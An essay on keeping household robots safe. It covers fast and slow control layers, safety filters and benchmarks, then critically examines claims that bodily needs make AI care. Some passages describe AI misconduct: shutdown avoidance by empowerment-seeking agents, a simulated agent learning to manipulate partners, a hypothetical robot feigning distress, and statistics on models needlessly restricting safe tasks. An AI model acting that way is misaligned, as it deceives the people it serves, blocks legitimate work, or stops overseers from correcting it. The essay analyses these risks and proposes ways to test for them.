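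A short question and answer might take four seconds. The robot has time for that while the pan is on the counter, but not when the child steps out. It then has at most 1.2 seconds to start braking, so it should brake first and ask afterwards. It can also ask about likely emergencies before it picks up the pan, or put the pan down to give itself time for a question.

If nobody answers, the robot should keep its more cautious setting and ask again later. The parent may be busy with the child, so the robot shouldn't treat the silence as agreement.

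## Keeping to human values when there is no time to reason

A robot that stores a preference only in its slow layer cannot apply it in time when a child steps into its path. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a similar problem between people and their machines.

### Wiener's argument, inside one robot

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the common belief that people can always step in and correct a machine they have built. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall even if the brakes work. The power to stop a machine is also useless to someone who doesn't know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He concluded that if a machine's action is too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt, people had better be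 sure beforehand that its purpose is what they really want.

Wiener added that the same problem arises whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever of them is faster. A robot with slow and fast layers contains such a pair. When the child steps out, the slow layer reacts too slowly, like the driver, so the fast layer must already contain whatever the family would want in that moment.

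One objection is that nobody can specify the right behaviour for every emergency in advance. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a safety lab called Convergent Robotics, say that defining safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child is an open problem because so many scenarios are possible.

Wiener's phrase "fast and irrevocable" narrows the problem. A gentle stop is fast, but the robot can undo it by driving on, whereas it can't undo spilling oil on someone. The fast layer therefore needs good judgement built in mainly for actions that can't be undone, and only for the few seconds before the slow layer can respond.

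### What happens when a robot stops to think

In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety depends on time pressure. They gave eight vision-language models control of an agent in a simulated city, where it had to follow pavements and crossings to a destination. At each step the model looked at camera images and chose to move, turn or wait. The city froze while the model decided in one version, but pedestrians and vehicles kept moving in the other.

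| | City pauses | City keeps moving | City keeps moving, model reasons more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Reached it with no collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.3 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was still deciding. Extra reasoning cut collisions during movement from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions during the longer pauses rose from 34.3 to 56.1. When one model, Fable, went from medium to higher reasoning effort, it made 11% more progress per decision, but its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

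The clock wasn't the only difference between the two versions, because the models in the moving city also received advice to prefer short moves. Real pedestrians might also step around a waiting robot more often. Still, the results show that these agents badly needed a fast layer to move them out of someone's way while they were thinking, and they had none.

### Training the policy on judged behaviour

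One way to put values into the fast layer is to train them in. Most vision-language-action models learn by copying people who operate robots, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in a survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. Training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action the operator took, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot had observed up to then, and $l$ is the instruction. The formula rewards the policy for matching the operator, whether or not the operator was careful. If someone once swung a pan over a toddler's head without spilling anything, the policy learns that too.

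Training on judged behaviour adds the missing information. A person or a simulator scores what the robot did, and the policy learns to avoid what scored badly. Xu and colleagues' simulator can score behaviour automatically because it records every collision. They used recorded trips to train an agent by reinforcement learning. Over the same distance, an agent trained only to copy had 3.4 times as many collisions as this one, and an agent that relied on written instructions had 8.9 times as many.

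Training makes the judgement part of the movement, so it adds no delay. Training can also cover things that are hard to put into a formula, such as which way to point a pair of scissors. But it gives no guarantee in an unfamiliar situation, and a family can't change the policy by asking.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, showed models pictures of a robot's situation and asked them to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, going ahead with limits or calling a person. They then trained two small models on 40,000 examples of good choices. On tasks that unfolded over several pictures, the smaller model went ahead before training in 75% of the cases that called for one of the other responses. Training cut this to zero, but the share of safe tasks that the model needlessly restricted rose from 10.5% to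 71.9%.

### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each command before it reaches the motors. The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, a formula for the robot's remaining safety margin.

For the pan, let $d$ be the distance to the child and $v$ the robot's speed, and suppose for now that the child stands still. The robot must stop at least 0.3 metres away and can brake at up to 1.2 m/s² without spilling the oil. The function is

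$$h(d, v) = d - 0.3 - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.2}$$

This is the distance that would be left over if the robot started to brake now. At zero it has to brake immediately, and below zero it is too late. Setting $h = 0$ gives the highest speed the filter permits:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2.4\,(d - 0.3)}$$

At 1 metre from the child that is 1.30 m/s, and at 0.4 metres it is 0.49 m/s.

A filter that only checked whether $h$ was positive would let the robot drive at full speed until the last moment. A control barrier function also limits how quickly the remaining room may shrink:

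$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The designer chooses the positive number $\alpha$. If the condition holds throughout, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts with enough room to stop will always have enough.

The function is useful only if the robot can always obey the condition. To check this, let $u$ be the commanded acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $\dot h = -v - vu/1.2$. For a moving robot the condition becomes

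$$u \le 1.2\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

When $h = 0$, this requires $u \le -1.2$, which is exactly the hardest braking that the oil allows. With more room, the requirement is milder. The robot can therefore always comply. The filter picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\,(u - u_{\text{policy}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \le 1.2\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

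With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a policy that commands a steady 0.5 m/s, the filter does nothing until the child is 0.65 metres away. If the robot is still moving at 0.5 m/s at 0.6 metres, the filter makes it decelerate at a rate of at least 0.26 m/s². The robot brakes harder if the remaining room keeps shrinking.

So far the child hasn't moved and the robot has responded instantly. If the child approaches at speed $w$ and the robot responds after $\tau$ seconds, the same reasoning as in the stopping calculation gives

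$$h = d - 0.3 - (v + w)\,\tau - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.2} - \frac{wv}{1.2}$$

| Child | Delay | Permitted speed at 1 m | Permitted speed at 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | None | 1.30 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| Stands still | 0.1 s | 1.18 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Stands still | 2.5 s | 0.27 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Walks at 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.52 m/s | Must already be still |

The filter belongs in the fast layer. If it had to wait 2.5 seconds for the slow layer to measure each distance, the robot could move past a motionless child at no more than 4 centimetres a second.

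A filter of this kind works with any policy, and an engineer can check its short formula far more easily than a network with billions of parameters. But the proof holds only under the conditions the equations describe. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking force, the robot could have too little room to stop even though the filter calculated that it had plenty.

### Limits that the slow layer writes

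A designer set the 0.3-metre clearance, but a slow layer could choose the clearance for each trip. Before the robot picks up the pan, the slow layer has time to recognise the oil, retrieve what the parents have said and set a clearance of 0.8 metres. At 1 metre from a motionless child, the permitted speed then drops from 1.30 to 0.69 m/s. If the parents want hot pans kept away from the playroom door, the slow layer can mark that part of the floor as closed. The fast layer enforces both limits without representing why they matter.

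This arrangement combines the slow layer's understanding with the fast layer's speed. People can read the limits in a log, and the family can change them by talking to the robot. The weak point is translating instructions into limits, since someone has to check that "be careful with hot things" becomes a sensible number.

Reasoning models can already influence movement in a similar way. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. But when locating the moment of a key event in a video, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and a child walking towards it would get 1.44 metres closer. An error of about a second is far too large for deciding when to brake, though it hardly matters for a limit set before the trip.

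### Do models follow written rules?

Limits stated in words help only if the model can apply them. In 2025 Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a set of tests of this ability, along with *robot constitutions*, written rules for how robots should behave. Their *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* notes that until recently, robot safety research was mostly about avoiding collisions. A robot that understands scenes and takes spoken requests can do harm in many other ways.

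*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second, harder version of the tests. One part uses scenarios based on American hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. When the scenarios were given as text, the three leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average.

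In another part, a model receives a picture and a rule about its own body, such as a limit of 10 kilograms per arm, and has to point to the things it may lift. The models tested broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of their answers. Many of the mistakes involved the shape and type of the gripper, which suggests that the models had a fair amount of information about injuries but little about the hardware they were supposed to control.

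Hansen and Xu found that newer models follow safety instructions better, but that smaller, quicker models generally scored lower and gained the most from extra reasoning time. This is a problem for fast control, because applying a written rule depends partly on reasoning that there is no time for in an emergency. Training may reduce how much reasoning is needed. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on 200 pictures with rules and short, structured reasoning. It broke fewer rules than any leading model and needed half as much reasoning as before training.

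The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests supervision. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as testing whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls involving the robot policy, can predict that a task is impossible, and can ask a person for help when it is unsure. These are the right things to expect of a slow layer, but a good score would be weak evidence about how the arm moves between decisions.

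### An agent that plans from values

Rules mostly tell a robot what to avoid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, tried to derive an agent's goals from values as well. They started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human motivation into ten kinds, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They adapted these into seven for a simulated home and gave each agent a list of weights $w$ for how much it cared about each one. Over a sequence of actions, the agent tries to maximise

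$$\Delta V = \sum_t w \cdot \Delta V_t$$

where $\Delta V_t$ lists how much each step advances each value. A language model proposes goals, such as a clean kitchen, and then criticises and revises its own list. A conventional planning program works out the steps.

Across ten scenarios this agent scored 17.1 on average, against 7.6 to 11.9 for four other designs. A language model assigned the scores, which broadly agreed with the judgements of 13 people. The agent accumulated more value than the other designs, but its behaviour reflected its assigned weights only about as well as theirs did. Four rounds of criticism raised its score from 12.4 to 17.1, so it too depends on having time to think.

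These values would not protect a child, because the simulated home had no other people in it and the researchers left out universalism, which covers care for everyone. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", which amounts to looking after the home. A developer could put care for others back in, but in a weighted sum, gains on another value could still outweigh it. Suppose the child's safety and a punctual dinner each have a weight of 0.5, and a shortcut past the child loses 2 units of safety and gains 3 of punctuality. The total is $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$, so the agent takes the shortcut.

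A safety filter would reject the shortcut no matter how late dinner was. The designer who chose 0.3 metres also made a tradeoff, since 3 metres would be safer but would make the robot useless in most kitchens. But the designer could make that tradeoff once, with time to think and evidence about burns. Weighted values are better suited to deciding what the robot should do this afternoon, within limits the weights can't override.

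### Distances without meanings

The barrier function for the pan depends only on distance and speed. It would let the robot hold out a knife to a toddler, provided the robot stopped 30 centimetres away. Alt and colleagues use the same example and point out that existing safety standards cover only harm from impact. The filter would also let the robot leave the pan on a low table and drive off, because the robot would be moving away from the child.

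The slow layer can fill some of this gap by labelling objects before the robot handles them. The fast layer then needs only a short table of rules, such as one that keeps anything labelled sharp or hot above 1.2 metres when a child is in the room. Objects the slow layer hasn't labelled yet are the difficult cases. It seems best to treat them as dangerous, even though this will make the robot slow at tidying up toys.

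### Permission that is out of date

Li and colleagues warn that the delay from a safety check can make a correct decision useless. A late limit that is also too loose is worse, because the robot acts on it. For example, if the slow layer sees that nobody is home and raises the robot's top speed to 0.8 m/s, and someone then opens the front door, the robot could keep moving at that speed until the slow layer lowers the limit.

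Each permission could have an expiry time, counted from the moment the camera took the picture. The slow layer takes 2.5 seconds to decide, so with a one-second expiry every permission would expire before it arrived. For a permission to stay in force until the next decision replaces it, the expiry time has to be 5 seconds, in which the robot can travel 4 metres.

Permissions from the slow layer should therefore depend only on things that can't change dangerously within 5 seconds, or that a fast sensor can check. In this case, a contact switch on the front door could cancel the higher speed at once. Restrictions don't need to expire in the same way, because an outdated restriction usually only slows the robot.

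### When stopping is the wrong response

Some filters and rules keep a robot safe by making it do nothing. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that safeguards which block dangerous actions also end the task. Many household dangers arise from ordinary requests as the situation changes, and the robot has to respond to them. Even the strongest models tend to be too cautious. In Cui and colleagues' single-picture tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks and GPT-6 Astra 41.7%.

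Suppose the oil is smoking on a lit hob and the child is standing right beside it. A robot that must keep 0.3 metres from the child can't reach the knob. Engineers can soften the filter by adding a term $\delta \ge 0$ that lets the robot break the condition at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\;(u - u_{\text{policy}})^2 + M\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h - \delta$$

A large $M$ makes the robot give way only when it has a strong reason. But the strength of the policy's proposal then affects how close the robot gets to a child, which brings back the problem of weighing one thing against another.

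A better remedy is to tie the limit to the harm it is meant to prevent. The 0.3-metre clearance was meant for a robot carrying hot oil. A robot with empty, padded hands moving at 0.1 m/s can touch a child without hurting anyone, so it can have a smaller clearance and reach past the child to the knob. The slow layer would select between the two limits, and the larger one would apply if it could not determine what the robot was holding.

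### Robots that can't simply switch off

A filter that slows the robot in time is enough only if the robot is safe when stationary. A standing humanoid that loses power can fall, which is why Agility's warehouse robot kneels.

The inverted pendulum from the balancing calculation gives a rough estimate of the time available. If a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres up is leaning by 1 degree when it loses power, it will be leaning by 10 degrees about 0.8 seconds later, assuming its legs stay rigid. The knees would probably fold sooner, and some grippers would open and drop the pan.

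Machinery standards distinguish several kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and Agility's category 1 stop cuts it after the machine halts. A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. A humanoid holding a pan of oil needs a category 2 stop, because it has to keep balancing and gripping the pan while it stands there.

*VoLo* (2026) describes a reasoning agent that holds its robot still if it needs to keep thinking in the middle of a task. That makes sense for an arm above a table, but a humanoid needs energy and active control to stand still, and in the kitchen it would be holding a pan of oil within reach of a child who can still move. After stopping, the humanoid should then back away and put the pan on the nearest surface the child can't reach. It should pick up a pan only when its battery has enough charge left to do this.

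### Approving the words and testing the movement

A robot's slow layer may give an excellent answer when asked how to carry hot oil near children, but a separate network, the robot policy, moves the arm. If the slow layer sends the instruction "carry the pan carefully to the table", the effect of "carefully" depends on whether the policy's training connected the word with slower or wider movements.

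An agent that judges a situation correctly can still go wrong before any instruction reaches its motors. Cui and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-6 Astra had correctly identified the danger and correctly decided to go ahead with limits. In 27.1% of them, the action or the limits it proposed were still inadequate. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests the next stage by sending the outputs of robot policies straight to a simulated arm and recording any unsafe behaviour during the task, even if the arm completes it.

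A small error rate also produces many mistakes when a robot moves often. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right will make 100 mistakes a day.

A tester can check whether a value has reached the fast layer by having the robot carry the same pan past a child-sized dummy 100 times, 50 with the instruction "carry the water" and 50 with "carry the hot oil", using cold water every time. If the robot's speed and distance from the dummy don't change with the instruction, the policy isn't responding to the danger that the words describe. The tester should also count how often the safety filter intervenes. If it intervenes on 40 trips out of 100, the filter may be working properly, but the policy hasn't learned to keep its distance. It also helps to record how far the robot exceeds each limit.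 Otherwise, if the limit is 30 centimetres, passing the dummy at 29 and knocking it over would each count as one violation.

Designers usually combine several protections. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. As with the camera and the radar, the combination works best if the protections fail independently.

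When the slow layer sets the filter's limits, those limits don't protect against the slow layer's own errors. If it misidentifies hot oil as water, it sets a small clearance, the filter enforces that clearance, and the policy receives an instruction to carry water. The tester should deliberately mislabel the pan and check whether anything still keeps it away from the dummy. A temperature sensor in the gripper could do this if it were wired to the filter instead of the slow layer.

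## Whether an agent must have bodily needs to care about people

People give the robot filters, rules and trained habits to keep the child safe, but the robot itself has nothing at stake. Some researchers think a robot would look after people more reliably if it also had to look after itself.

### From staying alive to caring

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* makes the case in terms of reinforcement learning. It starts with an agent that is part of the world it acts in, so the world can blur its camera, wear out its motors or damage the network that chooses its actions. Most simulated agents face little of this because their designers keep the simulation from affecting the agent's working parts.

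The agent also drifts towards *terminal states*, from which no action leads anywhere else, such as a flat battery with nobody to charge it. The paper concludes that an agent can last only if it has a drive to keep itself working. That is true of an animal in the wild, but a robot whose owners charge and repair it can last for years without such a drive.

An agent trying to survive can't foresee every danger, so its best strategy is to keep its options open. The paper measures this by *empowerment*, roughly how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens next. In a world where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can get to any of eight rooms has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If someone locks half the rooms, it has 2 bits. If its battery is flat, it can only stay where it is, so it has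 $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

People affect these options. They can open doors, charge the robot or get in its way, so the robot has to learn what they can do and what they need. The paper argues that cooperation usually opens up more options than conflict, which gives the robot a reason to keep people safe and capable.

So far in the argument, people matter to the agent only because they are useful. To explain how it could come to care about them, the paper argues that an agent which is part of the world, and controls even its own body imperfectly, has no sharp boundary around itself. It may come to count other agents as part of itself if they are reliable and coordinate well with it. Protecting their options would then also protect its own. The paper compares this to how quickly social animals identify with others that copy them or move in time with them.

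I find this step hard to accept for the household robot, because toddlers are neither reliable nor well coordinated. A robot that drew its boundary this way might include its charging dock before it included the child.

The paper also predicts that a mortal agent will avoid actions that can't be undone, because they permanently reduce its options. That habit would be useful in a robot carrying oil, but a burn that scars the child for life may not reduce the robot's own options.

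### Rewarding an agent for meeting its needs

*Homeostasis* means keeping internal conditions, such as temperature or energy, close to the values at which a body works well. In reinforcement learning, the usual approach is to reward the agent for getting closer to a set point. If the drive $D_t$ measures how far the agent is from its set point at time $t$, the reward is

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

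where $\beta$ sets the scale.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used this reward in several small simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves along a row of five squares. Food is at one end, and a hungry partner who can't reach it is at the other. The set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and $\beta$ is 100. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy, and a piece of food adds 0.1.

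If the agent eats when its energy is −0.3, its energy rises to −0.203 and it earns

$$100 \times (0.3^2 - 0.203^2) \approx 4.9$$

At −0.1 the same food gives a reward of only 1.0, and at +0.05 it gives a penalty of 1.9 because the agent is already full. The agent can therefore learn when to eat without anyone writing a rule.

To see whether such an agent would share, Yoshida and Man varied what it knew and what its reward counted. Some agents could observe their partner's energy. Others had a drive that included their partner's:

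$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the agent is at −0.1, its partner is at −0.6, and the agent is standing next to its partner with a piece of food.

| What the drive includes | Reward for eating | Reward for passing the food |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own energy | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Its own energy and half its partner's drive | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Half its partner's drive only | −0.2 | 5.3 |

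Agents learned to share when their drive included their partner's, but not when they were rewarded only for meeting their own needs, even if they could observe that their partner was hungry. In a version where agents had to infer their partner's energy from its outward expression, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent only perceived its partner's need and for 2,100 to 2,800 steps when that need also entered its drive. The agents learned to read these expressions by studying their own, which worked because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. A robot and a child express need differently, so a robot would learn much less about a crying child from its own low battery.

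So needs alone didn't produce care. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, concluded that helping seems to require some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern with a much simpler, hand-written controller. The agent shared food when its partner's distress affected its own regulation, and stopped when Sanyal cut that link or gave it the wrong partner's energy level. When staying alive took more energy, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried led to a rescue in time. Sanyal also points out that without the link, nothing about the partner could affect the agent's choices, so the result doesn't rule out that observing a need could be enough in a richer system.

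Neither study tested the bottom row of the table, a helper with no needs of its own. The arithmetic suggests that it would share at least as readily as an agent with needs, which may feed itself first. For example, if an agent's own energy were −0.3, eating the food would bring more reward than passing it unless its partner's energy was below about −0.55. A robot with a nearly flat battery could similarly have to choose between recharging and helping the child.

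*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* cites the sharing experiments as evidence that an agent cares once its self extends to others. But in those experiments the researchers made that extension by adding the partner's hunger to the agent's reward, whereas the argument requires an agent that extends its self without help. A defender can fairly reply that these agents were rewarded for reducing hunger, not for surviving or keeping their options open over a long life, so nobody has yet tested the full argument.

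### What the dot test shows

Drawing on neuroscience, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues argue in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) that AI developers have worked on external embodiment, such as controlling a robot arm, and neglected internal embodiment. They want models to track internal variables such as energy and heat stress, which would change over time and affect what the model finds rewarding. The paper appeared in *Neuron* in 2026 (McNulty, 2026, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*).

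In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, researcher Marco Iacoboni says that a system without internal costs has no "intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". The research team's suggestions include signals for uncertainty and processing load. A robot that slows down when it is unsure would be safer, but it could do that without having needs of its own.

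The paper illustrates what models lack with a picture of about a dozen dots placed on the joints of a human body. People easily recognise a person when such dots move, and often from a single frame, which is what the models were given. Gemini 2.0 described it as a constellation. Some newer models recognised a person, but when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, all three models they tried failed.

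The same group, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), then built a larger test from recordings of real movements. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, they showed six models 228 clips of moving dots that represented one or two people in actions such as walking, dancing or shaking hands. One task was to pick the right description from three. Across the tasks, the models' average scores for clips of one person ranged from 34% to 40%, where guessing on the three-way choice would give 33%. People scored about 93%, though only two people took the test. Newer models have since replaced all six and might do better.

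The models were bad at recognising human movement from dots, but these results don't show that lacking a body was the cause. Each model received only eight small frames per clip, which the researchers list as one of several technical explanations. UCLA Health attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also mentions that newborns, who have never walked, can recognise the dots. Evolution may have prepared them for the task, in which case a model might get the same ability from training.

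Models trained on ordinary videos may also learn to ignore bodies. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) describes a network trained to identify five actions from normal video frames. It was right 57% of the time on normal frames, 40% on frames showing only the background, and 20% on frames showing only the body, which is the same as guessing. Adding information about bodies doesn't automatically fix such problems. In *SOMA* (2026), researchers trained two models on body-motion data alongside video from a wearable camera, and the gains were small and uneven.

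Recognising a person is also different from caring about one, so a robot could identify the child perfectly and keep going. The rotated picture does suggest a practical danger, since a robot might fail to recognise a child who appears rotated because they are lying on the floor. The braking reflex would still stop the robot, because it responds to anything in the robot's path.

### Needing people and using them

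In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models make things up, and are hard to align, because they don't care about the truth. They propose agents that learn by interacting with the world and that prioritize their own continued existence and their bonds with people. Aligning such an agent would mean adjusting its goals, much as people do when raising children or training pets. They think this would be more natural than editing huge datasets, though they accept that the agents would still need oversight.

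Paolo and colleagues define embodiment so broadly that a network router which learns from its traffic qualifies. They also consider social media recommender systems closer to embodiment than language models are. A recommender learns almost entirely from its users and stays in use only if it holds their attention. They see this as an opportunity for alignment, while acknowledging that such systems can encourage addiction. To me it looks like a counterexample, because the recommender depends on people and models them closely, yet it can do well by keeping them up late at night.

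Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent that shows how need could lead to manipulation. Its health can only fall, and it dies when it reaches zero health. In each encounter a scripted partner makes a request, and the agent can answer or refuse, with or without asking for protection. It learns which ways of speaking persuade which partners to protect it, and chooses whatever should prolong its life most.

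At full health, an encounter without protection costs the agent about 4 units of health on top of the cost of its action. Refusing the request while pleading for protection costs 0.25, and answering it costs 1.75. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of protection by more than

$$\frac{1.75 - 0.25}{4} = 37.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

If pleading alone works nearly as well, the agent does better by refusing. A household robot with similar incentives might learn that the parents charge it sooner when it seems distressed, and act distressed while the child needs help.

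Defenders of the care argument reply that exploitation is short-sighted, because people who are worse off have less to offer and conflict leaves everyone with fewer options. This is often true between partners of similar power who need each other for a long time. It is less true when one side has little to offer or can't retaliate. Farmers, for example, depend on their hens and know a lot about keeping them healthy, but still eat them.

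### Switching off an agent that wants to continue

An agent that is switched off can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high therefore has a reason to avoid anyone who might switch it off. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* acknowledges this risk but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities.

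Comparing a vulnerable agent with a powerful, indifferent one doesn't help someone choosing a kitchen robot, because they can buy one that is neither powerful nor worried about its survival. The hope that a vulnerable agent would accept correction needs evidence, since many vulnerable animals bite when someone tries to restrain them.

A designer could put the off switch in separate hardware that the robot's learned policy can't override. The switch would work once pressed, but the policy might still learn to keep the robot away from a parent coming to press it. It would be safer not to reward the robot for staying on. It can still monitor its battery and return to the charger without that reward, as robot vacuum cleaners do.

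### Caring without a body

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. If that is right, an agent could understand exactly how fragile bodies are and use that knowledge for any purpose, whether to care for people or to hurt them.

Some defenders of embodiment answer that physical agents can't pursue just any goal, because machines depend on people to mine metals, run power stations and replace broken parts. A machine designed to keep itself running would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, whatever its other goals. But that reason would disappear once other machines could do the work. Even before then, the machine would depend only on people in general, so the reason wouldn't make a robot brake for one child.

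Models that have no bodies and don't have to keep themselves alive already follow many human norms, which is also a difficulty for the view that caring about people requires bodily needs. In the tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude models nearly always behaved well in written scenarios. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for beneficial traits also led to aligned behaviour in other contexts.

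Proponents of bodily needs regard such good behaviour as superficial. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) compares today's methods to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves, because developers train a model on vast amounts of data first and teach it to behave afterwards. The objection has some force, since people do find ways to make trained models misbehave. But the Claude model that brought a toddler a knife had misread its surroundings, and needing to keep a battery charged wouldn't have corrected that error.

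### Settling for bounded alignment

Minai doesn't expect any generally intelligent agent, embodied or not, to be perfectly aligned. A robot waiter or nursing assistant has to handle situations nobody foresaw, so it needs autonomy, creativity and drives of its own, including self-preservation. The same traits would let it deceive or disobey. Minai therefore proposes *bounded alignment*, in which an agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

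Minai would teach values from the start and in stages, as people do with children, so that early lessons still constrain the agent when it becomes more capable. He thinks adding kill switches would be futile because millions of independent agents would live and learn outside human control.

This conclusion follows partly from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. A robot that carries pans doesn't need that kind of intelligence, and it can have an off switch.

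Bounded alignment, meaning acceptable behavior almost always, is a reasonable expectation for much of what a robot does, but it is too weak a standard for carrying hot oil. If the robot carries a hot pan four times a day and behaves acceptably on 99.9% of trips, it will behave unacceptably about once every 250 days. That may be tolerable if the robot only puts the pan on the wrong mat. To prevent spills near the child, the robot still needs limits that don't depend on its character.

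### An experiment that could settle it

Most of the disagreement is about whether bodily needs create care and whether they make existing care more reliable. An experimenter could test both questions with four versions of one robot, all with the same sensors, reasoning model and latency.

| Robot | Must maintain itself | Trained to protect people |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
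| D | Yes | Yes |

If B, which has needs but no training, helps people more than A, which has neither, then needs can create care. If D, which has both, protects people more reliably than C, which has only training, then needs add something to training. The sharing experiments covered only B and D, so they couldn't show whether D's needs contributed anything.

A fair test of the care argument would have B live for a long time among people who can repay its help, then meet someone who obviously can't, such as a toddler. If B helps only those who can repay it, it has learned to exchange help rather than to care about people.

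The robots should also face situations in which serving their own needs and caring for people could lead to different actions. A child might need help when the battery is almost flat, or show distress in a way not seen in training, such as choking silently. In another trial, a parent would reach for the off switch while the robot was busy. Kadambi and colleagues propose separate tests of whether a model keeps its internal state stable and whether it helps others. A robot could pass the first by recharging while a child was in trouble, so it makes sense to test both at once.

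An experimenter would need about 200 trials of each robot to distinguish one that helps 80% of the time from one that helps 90% of the time. They would also have to train each version many times, because robots trained the same way can behave differently. Yoshida and Man used 20 runs per condition. The experimenter could do all of this in a simulator, without a real child or real oil.

The results might show that D notices the choking child more often than C but also keeps away from the parent who wants to switch it off. A designer would then have to find out whether D could still notice the child as often without avoiding the parent.
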